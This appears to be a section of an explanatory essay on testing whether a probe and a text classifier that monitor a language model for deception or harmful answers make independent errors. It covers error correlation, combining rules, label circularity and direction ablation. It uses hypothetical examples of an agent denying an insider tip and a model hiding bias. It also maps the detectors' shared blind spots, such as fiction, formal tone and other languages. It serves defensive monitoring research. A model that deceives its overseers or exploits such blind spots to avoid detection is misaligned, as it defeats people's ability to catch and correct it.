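The probe and the small classifier together missed the fewest harmful answers and performed substantially better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues then used Spearman correlation to measure how similarly the detectors rank the exchanges. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. They infer that probes and external classifiers make more independent errors than pairs of external classifiers do.

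The combination result supports the claim that the probe contributes something. The correlation is not enough to support the inference about errors, because it is calculated over all the exchanges and depends very little on the few that a detector gets wrong. Suppose each of two detectors scores 1,000 harmful exchanges and misses the 10 it scores lowest. If both miss the same 10 but rank the other 990 in unrelated orders, their Spearman correlation is only about 0.03. If their rankings are identical except that the first detector's lowest 10 swap places with the next 10 in the second's ranking, the correlation is above 0.999, but they have no misses in common.

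The 7,000 exchanges in the test included both harmful and harmless answers, so the correlation mixes shared signal with shared error, as it does for two probes. They also lacked the most important false alarms, which occur in ordinary conversations. The researchers used a separate collection of ordinary conversations to set every detector to a 0.1% refusal rate, but detectors with the same refusal rate may refuse different conversations. They mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, so its false alarms probably differ somewhat from those of the text classifiers.

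Two detectors can be "more independent" than another pair and still be far from independent. Suppose their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 among harmless exchanges, and each detector wrongly flags 1% of those exchanges. Both will flag the same 0.13% or so, which is 13 times the 0.01% expected if their false alarms were unrelated. But if the detectors are equally good and their scores have this correlation among harmful exchanges too, they perform better together than either does alone. A pair can therefore be worth combining even when multiplying the two likelihood ratios would give a badly wrong result.

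The researchers chose α separately for each pair to give the best result on the test set, which usually makes a combination look better than it would on new data. This is probably a minor problem here, because they tuned only one number, they did so for every pair, and equal weights were nearly optimal for the probe and the small classifier.

The probe and the external classifiers learned from the same kind of synthetic data, and the probe's labels came from another text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. These were soft labels, meaning scores between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose the labeling classifier gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 0.2 and a harmless recipe a score of 0.01. Hard labels would record both as 0, but soft labels train the probe to score the chemistry question higher. Other classifiers trained on similar data may have the same tendency,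 and all of them would then give their highest false scores to the same harmless questions.

This should have made the probe more like the text classifiers, so its lower correlation with them is more impressive. The probe performed similarly with hard labels, but it may not have made the same errors. A language model also graded the test answers, so any blind spot it shared with the text classifier that wrote the labels would not show up in the results.

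### Requiring both alarms or accepting either

A team with a probe and a text classifier must also decide when to act. It can act only when both flag an answer (an AND rule) or when at least one does (an OR rule). The AND rule raises fewer false alarms than the OR rule but misses more deception.

Which rule helps depends on which errors the detectors share. The next table uses the earlier detectors, which each flag 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. "Half of false alarms" means 5% of honest answers trigger both detectors, and "all misses" means the detectors miss the same deceptive answers. The last column shows what one detector could achieve with its threshold set to match the pair's false alarm rate, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

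| Rule | Errors shared | Honest answers flagged | Deceptive answers flagged | One detector at the same false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | None | 1% | 81% | 59% |
| AND | Half of false alarms | 5% | 81% | 82% |
| AND | All misses | 1% | 90% | 59% |
| OR | None | 19% | 99% | 95% |
| OR | Half of false alarms | 15% | 99% | 94% |
| OR | All misses | 19% | 90% | 95% |

Requiring both alarms works well when the detectors' false alarms are unrelated. When half of the false alarms coincide, the pair does no better than one detector with a stricter threshold. Accepting either alarm (the OR rule) needs the detectors' misses to be unrelated. If they miss the same answers, the rule adds false alarms without catching any more deception. Shared false alarms don't harm the OR rule, because an answer that both detectors wrongly flag counts only once.

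McKenzie and colleagues propose using a low-compute probe as a first filter and sending only the conversations it flags to a monitor that uses more compute. If the second monitor makes the final decision, this is an AND rule, so the system misses every lie that the probe misses. The probe therefore usually needs a low threshold, so that it passes on nearly every deceptive answer, along with many honest ones.

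*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) illustrates how easily a good result from an AND rule can look like evidence of independence. In the study, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the name that appears only once. The first monitor flags a prompt when a sparse autoencoder feature for a particular name is strongly active. The second is a hand-written rule that finds the name that appears twice and chooses the other one.

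Both monitors caught every positive case. The autoencoder monitor had false alarm rates of 1% on familiar sentences, 3% with new places and objects, and 4% with a new sentence pattern. The rule had no false alarms, and neither did the two monitors together. Munigety concludes that the autoencoder's false alarms are uncorrelated with the rule's failures, and presents the result as an example of defence in depth.

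The experiment can't support that conclusion because the rule never failed. The correct answers follow from the sentence template, and the rule applies the same template, so it had no false alarms by construction. The AND combination flags a prompt only when both monitors do, so it would still have scored perfectly if the autoencoder monitor had flagged every negative prompt. The correlation between the two monitors' errors is undefined because the rule made none, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. The combination also didn't improve on the rule, which had the same perfect score on its own.

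Later in the study, Munigety gives the rule a 5% failure rate to represent the messier sentences of a real customer-service system. Requiring both monitors to flag an error then catches at most 94% of errors, while the autoencoder monitor alone catches 99%. The 94% is what we would expect if the two monitors missed errors independently, since 0.99 × 0.95 is about 0.94. But Munigety assumed the rule's failures in the simulation, so this doesn't show that a real rule would fail on different sentences from the autoencoder.

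The simulation does show how costs affect the choice. Munigety assumes that 2% of the system's replies contain an error, that a missed error costs $50, and that checking a correct reply costs $0.42. The autoencoder monitor alone then costs about $9 per 1,000 replies. The AND rule, with a detection rate of 94%, would cost at least $60 per 1,000 replies in missed errors. When 20% of replies contain errors, the OR rule is cheapest.

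## How can the independence of two detectors be tested?

Several experiments can reveal ways in which two detectors are not independent evidence, but no single experiment can show that they are. Suppose the trading agent's boss wants to know whether to count a flag from the probe and a flag from the text classifier as two pieces of evidence. A team could investigate in seven steps. The first two need little more than the detectors' documentation, so the team should do them before any experiment that takes a lot of work.

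### Step 1: name the property, the population and the rival explanations

The team must decide what qualifies as deception before it can count errors. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without thinking about what its owner believes. A bluffing poker player does think about what the opponent will believe, and only this last kind is the strategic deception that Smith and colleagues want detectors to find.

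Some cases are hard to place on this scale. In one of their examples, a model summarises loan applications and a second copy makes the decisions. Training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalises it for mentioning nationality, so it learns to describe the other applicants more critically. The model could be planning to hide the bias or just acting out of habit. When neither detector flags such a summary, both have missed a case if the model had a plan, but neither has made a mistake if it was only a habit.

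Smith and colleagues suggest placing the model in closely related scenarios that change its beliefs. For example, the team could tell the trading agent that its boss has already read all its messages. An agent that lies to mislead would probably stop denying the tip, while one with a fixed habit of denial would continue. If the agent continues, its denials are weaker examples of strategic deception, and the team may need to leave them out of the test.

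The team must also specify which answers it cares about, such as replies to compliance questions in everyday use, and list innocent reasons both detectors might flag an answer, such as role-play or a familiar topic. If one detector targets false statements and the other targets an intention to mislead, the team must choose one of these as H, because an error count for one is weak evidence about the other.

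### Step 2: list what the channels share

Next, the team compares the two detectors at each stage, from input to threshold. The team can use anything the detectors share to identify an error both might make and a way to test for it.

| Shared item | Joint error it could cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Both miss a lie because the conversation they receive omits the tip | Restore the missing messages |
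| Model | Both depend on a model that represents acting and lying in the same way | Compare with a detector that doesn't use this model |
| Labels | Both flag a fictional villain's lines | Relabel a sample by another method |
| Training prompts | Both flag honest answers that resemble the deceptive examples | Test honest answers with and without the resemblance |
| Threshold data | Both exceed their stated false alarm rate on fiction | Reset the thresholds on a sample that includes fiction |

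An overlap may be harmless, and detectors with no overlap can still err together, so the list only tells the team what to test.

### Step 3: measure joint errors

The team now runs both detectors on answers it already knows to be honest or deceptive. It counts how many honest answers both detectors flag and how many deceptive answers both miss. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, the rate at which both make each type of error should be close to the product of their separate rates for that error.

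Good detectors make this hard to measure because they rarely err. If each flags 1% of honest answers, independence predicts one joint false alarm in 10,000. Finding five would be strong evidence of dependence, because when the expected number is one, the probability of five or more is

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

A smaller test can say almost nothing.

| True joint false alarm rate | Chance of no joint false alarms in 500 honest answers | Chance of five or more in 10,000 |
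|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 95% | 0.4% |
| 0.02% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 97% |
| 0.5% (half of each detector's false alarms) | 8% | above 99.9% |

With 500 honest answers, a team will most likely find no joint false alarms, even if the true rate is ten times the rate expected under independence. If it finds none, it can conclude only that the joint rate is probably below 0.6%, which is sixty times the expected rate. A single joint false alarm would suggest that the detectors aren't independent, but the team couldn't tell whether the true rate was three times the expected rate or fifty times.

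Even the larger test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Five joint false alarms in 10,000 mean that the second detector flagged about 5 of the 100 honest answers that the first one flagged. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 1.6% to 11%. If the second detector also flags 90% of the deceptive answers that the first one flags, its flag multiplies the odds of deception by about 18, compared with 90 if the detectors were independent. Given the confidence interval, the true multiplier could be anywhere from 8 to 55.

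These calculations assume that each answer is a separate case. If a team produces 10,000 answers from 100 prompt templates, five joint false alarms from one template are closer to one observation than to five.

If the team only wants to know what a second flag adds, it can avoid most of the work of labelling 10,000 answers by hand. It runs both detectors on everyday answers and labels only those that the first detector flags. If 1% of the answers are deceptive and the first detector catches 90% of them, the team labels about 190 answers, of which 90 are deceptive. It can't measure joint misses this way, because nobody checks the answers that neither detector flagged.

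Testing independence takes fewer cases with joint misses than with joint false alarms, because misses are usually more common. If two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive answers and are independent, both should miss the same answer about once in 100. The probability of five joint misses in 100 would be about 0.3%. The difficulty is finding 100 answers that everyone agrees are deceptive.

### When the labels are wrong

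If the labels come from one of the detectors, the test is circular and favours a second detector that merely copies the first. In the earlier example, where both detectors have 10% false alarm rates, the first flags 1,080 of 10,000 answers, and 990 of those are honest. If the team treats the first detector's flags as the truth, a copy of it appears to have no false alarms and no misses, although the two share 990 false alarms. An independent second detector appears to catch only 17% of deceptive answers.

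Circularity can be less obvious, as when one language model labels the test answers and another from the same family serves as the text classifier. Researchers also take labels from a model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this practice sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. If the text classifier also takes that reasoning as input, its outputs and the labels have the same source.

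Ordinary labelling mistakes can have the opposite effect and make independent detectors look dependent. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 answers labelled honest are actually deceptive. Two independent detectors that each catch 90% of deceptive answers will both flag about eight of these ten. If each detector also has a 1% false positive rate, both will wrongly flag about one of the honest answers. The team would then count about nine joint false alarms where it expected one, although only one label in 1,000 was wrong. Someone who hasn't seen the detectors' scores should therefore recheck the labels for every apparent joint error and for a sample of the other answers.

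Even established datasets contain such mistakes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, noticed that a sparse autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labelled grammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature matched the majority verdict considerably more often than an ordinary probe. Many of the feature's apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the labels, unless the three language models made the same mistakes.

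### Comparing two properties and two methods

Counting joint errors doesn't reveal what causes them. Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed a similar problem with personality tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They pointed out that a test score depends partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the method, and recommended measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

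In one of their examples, from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated one another's character. Ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Apparently the children mostly had a general opinion of each classmate, which affected every rating they gave.

A team could build the same kind of matrix for deception and harmful content, using a probe and a text classifier for each. The test set should contain equal numbers of all four combinations (honest or deceptive, harmless or harmful), so that a real link between the properties doesn't affect the results. The table gives two invented sets of results.

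| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, deception text classifier | Property | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Harm probe, harm text classifier | Property | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe, harm probe | Method | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Deception text classifier, harm text classifier | Method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Deception probe, harm text classifier | Neither | 0.15 | 0.55 |
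| Harm probe, deception text classifier | Neither | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The two deception detectors agree equally well in both results. In result A, their agreement is much stronger than the correlation between different properties measured by the same method. In result B, it is weaker than that correlation, so the deception probe correlates more strongly with the harm probe than with the other deception detector. The correlations in the last two rows are also high in result B, although those pairs share neither a property nor a method. Perhaps all four detectors respond to words that suggest wrongdoing, such as "insider".

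Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, different methods' scores for the same property should have a correlation clearly above zero. Second, that correlation should exceed the correlations between scores that share neither property nor method. Third, it should exceed the correlations between scores that share only a method. Fourth, the properties should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them, which a team can check only with three or more properties. Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often failed even the second requirement.

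Result A is encouraging, but it doesn't establish conditional independence. If both deception detectors wrongly flag fiction and neither harm detector does, the shared error raises only the first row and looks like correct agreement about deception. The matrix can reveal a proxy that affects detectors of several properties, but joint error counts are needed to find one that affects only the deception detectors.

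Researchers rarely collect the data for such a matrix. *Case Study*, a critical assessment of probing, presents one for standard linear probes with every comparison left blank, because a typical study applies one method to one concept.

### Step 4: measure incremental value

The team next tests whether adding the second detector improves on the first alone. It fits one rule to the first score and another to both scores, then compares the rules on answers not used for fitting. If the rule with both scores does better, the second score helps on this population, but it may only be averaging out the first detector's random errors in reading the same feature. To check, the team can replace the second detector with a retrained copy of the first and see whether the improvement is just as large.

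If combining the two detectors' scores works no better than using the first detector alone, the second is probably redundant for this task, provided the test was large enough and the combining rule could use the information in the second score. For example, if the combination is informative only when the detectors disagree, a rule that adds their scores would show no improvement.

Kantamneni and colleagues carried out a large test of added value, though with whole types of probe rather than one pair of detectors. They asked whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features would improve a researcher's results if that researcher already had five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each of 113 datasets, they used validation data to choose the best method, first from the standard five and then from a set that also included the autoencoder probes.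 They then calculated

gain = test AUROC of the choice from the larger set − test AUROC of the choice from the standard set

With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Choosing from a larger set of methods can give worse results because the one that performs best on the validation data may have done so by chance. The researchers had expected autoencoder probes to help in harder conditions, but they found no average gain when they cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. Validation results would have been misleading with mislabelled training data or unfamiliar test data, so for these conditions they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage.

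Subhash and Josh recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that in the team's early results, autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, until the researchers stopped choosing the winner by its test score. When the autoencoder probes combined information across all the tokens in a text, they won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could also use every token. A second deception detector can gain the same unfair advantage if it receives more of the conversation than the first.

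A commenter on the post objected that the main experiments used one layer, chosen because the standard methods did best there. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that performance on probing tasks is only a stand-in for how useful autoencoders are more broadly.

The more important limitation for testing independence is that their procedure selects one method per dataset instead of combining scores. A second detector can be worse than the first on every dataset and still improve the combined score. The trading agent's boss would use both flags, so the team should test the combination.

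### Step 5: change a suspected proxy

If steps 3 and 4 suggest that both detectors depend on the same proxy, the team can change the proxy without changing whether the answer is true. For example, if it suspects formal tone, it can rewrite plain, honest answers in a formal style and run both detectors again. Because any rewriting might affect the scores, it should also test control versions that change as many words but keep the plain style.

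Suppose each detector originally flags 1% of the honest answers, and the control versions make no difference. After the formal rewriting, the probe flags 8%, the text classifier flags 6%, and 5% trigger both. If the false alarms were independent, both detectors would flag only about 0.5% of the answers. Formality therefore causes false alarms in both detectors, mostly on the same answers. If only the probe's rate had risen, formality couldn't explain why the detectors agree, though some other proxy might. If neither rate had changed, the team could rule out formality as a shared cause, at least for the range of styles it tried.

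This experiment also eases the sample-size problem, because joint errors will be common if the proxy strongly affects both detectors. At a joint false-alarm rate of 5%, 500 honest answers would give about 25 joint false alarms. To estimate the joint rate in everyday use, the team would still have to find out how often formal answers occur there.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a proxy that such an experiment could test. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, the ChatGPT passages more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An autoencoder feature that responds mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 on the task. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe on other text, it too was most active on punctuation. Both methods could therefore be using the last character of a passage to attribute it to ChatGPT. Deleting the final full stop would show how much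 of their agreement depends on it.

Some proxies are difficult to separate from the property. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which one changes and the other doesn't. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If every deceptive answer in a dataset is about finance, more answers of the same kind won't show whether a detector responds to deception or to finance.

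When rewriting isn't possible, statistical controls can help. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that appears to recognise grammatical categories but may only recognise words, since many words nearly always belong to one category. To check, Shen and colleagues predict the activations from several known properties at once, then leave out one property and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. If leaving out grammatical category makes no difference, category adds nothing to the prediction beyond word identity. A team could do the same with deception and formality. Shen and colleagues caution that the method is observational, so it can't show which properties the model uses.

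### Step 6: remove one probe's direction

A team can also intervene on the activations. If u is the direction that probe A reads, scaled to length 1, the team replaces each set of activations h with

h − (h · u)u

Removing everything along u makes probe A give every answer the same score. The team then checks whether probe B still works. The result doesn't prove whether the two probes read the same feature, because B can fail even if it reads a different feature and can still work even if it reads the same one.

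The earlier example of a layer with two numbers shows that two probes aren't necessarily independent just because each still works after the other's direction is removed. Probes A and B each read a different noisy copy of the same quantity z. Removing A's direction sets A's number to zero but leaves B's score unchanged, and removing B's direction doesn't affect A. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence for separate mechanisms, but here both probes depend on z.

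A probe can also fail after the other probe's direction is removed even though the two have nothing useful in common. In the other earlier example, probes with weights (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) share only a large weight on a number that never changes. Removing the first probe's direction changes the second probe's effective weights to (0.3, −0.9, 1). The second probe loses nine-tenths of the constant that its threshold relied on and picks up variation from a number it previously ignored, so it may stop working properly. Removing a few unrelated directions with a similar cosine to B's weights would show how much damage to expect from the procedure itself.

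Removing the direction at an earlier layer and then running the remaining layers is closer to a test of a common cause, because the removal can affect both copies of z. But later layers may rebuild what the team removed, and the removal may also damage other features that B depends on.

For a probe and a text classifier, the test is even weaker. If the team keeps the original transcript, the classifier's score can't change, because the classifier never uses the activations. If the model writes a new answer after the removal, that answer may no longer be deceptive, so a lower classifier score could be correct.

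Researchers also remove directions to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. In 2026, an independent researcher did this for refusal and sycophancy, using two methods to find the directions. One took the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples, and the other used logistic regression. On Llama 3, both methods detected sycophancy well, but only removing the difference-in-averages direction reduced it. On Gemma 2, only removing the logistic regression direction reduced refusal, while removing the difference-in-averages direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Two probes can therefore detect the same behaviour while the model depends on only one of their directions.

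The researcher's explanation is that the difference between averages can include a confounding property such as formality. The researcher removed the largest source of variation within the groups and recalculated the Gemma direction. Removing this corrected direction reduced refusals by 17 points. The proposed check compares the original and corrected directions, uses their cosine to choose one, removes it at every token and raises an alarm if the behaviour doesn't clearly change. It found a working direction in all 17 cases that had one and raised an alarm in the other five.

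That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researcher set the cosine threshold using the same 22 cases and is least confident that the threshold will carry over to other features. The researcher tested two features in four model families, searched only for single directions, and warns that other parts of a model may restore what the procedure removes. A probe that fails this check can still be a good detector, because it can detect deception from a by-product that the model never uses. However, that by-product may not accompany deception in new situations.

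### State the assumptions

The conclusion from a removal experiment depends on assumptions about what the procedure removed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these identification assumptions and argue that researchers should state them whenever they make causal claims about a model's internals. One assumption is that the feature lies in the part of the activations that the researchers changed, and another is that they removed the feature completely. If removal has no effect, the model may not need the feature, or the feature may be spread across directions that the researchers did not change.

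Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as the size of an intervention's effect, when they needed to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so these figures don't show how common the problem is across the field.

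In a second audit of 30 papers, two people again found no dedicated sections. This is very weak further evidence, because they read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. They also agreed little on whether papers disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The recommendation is still sensible without these numbers. A team that reports "probe B survived the removal of probe A's direction" should add that this counts as evidence of separate features only if B wasn't reading a copy of the feature that A reads.

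Joshi and colleagues set a similar limit on what interventions can show. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, researchers can claim that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

### Step 7: repeat on new kinds of cases

The joint error rates and the effects of interventions may change with the type of answer. The team should therefore repeat the earlier measurements on fiction, other languages, new topics and any other types of answer it expects in use. It should hold back some of these types until it has finished adjusting the detectors.

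A detector that seems to recognise a concept may depend on something much narrower. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. If two deception detectors both depend on English expressions of denial, they could make unrelated errors in English but both miss the same lies in French.

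If the detectors err together on a new type of answer, the team shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios for that type. It can treat those answers separately or retrain one detector and start again. If the errors look unrelated on every new type, the case for independence is stronger, but only for types like these. Even if a team could choose ten types at random and test each thoroughly, finding no dependence in any of them would not rule out dependence in up to about a quarter of all types. Independence measured on ordinary answers also may not hold for answers that someone has selected because they pass one of the detectors.
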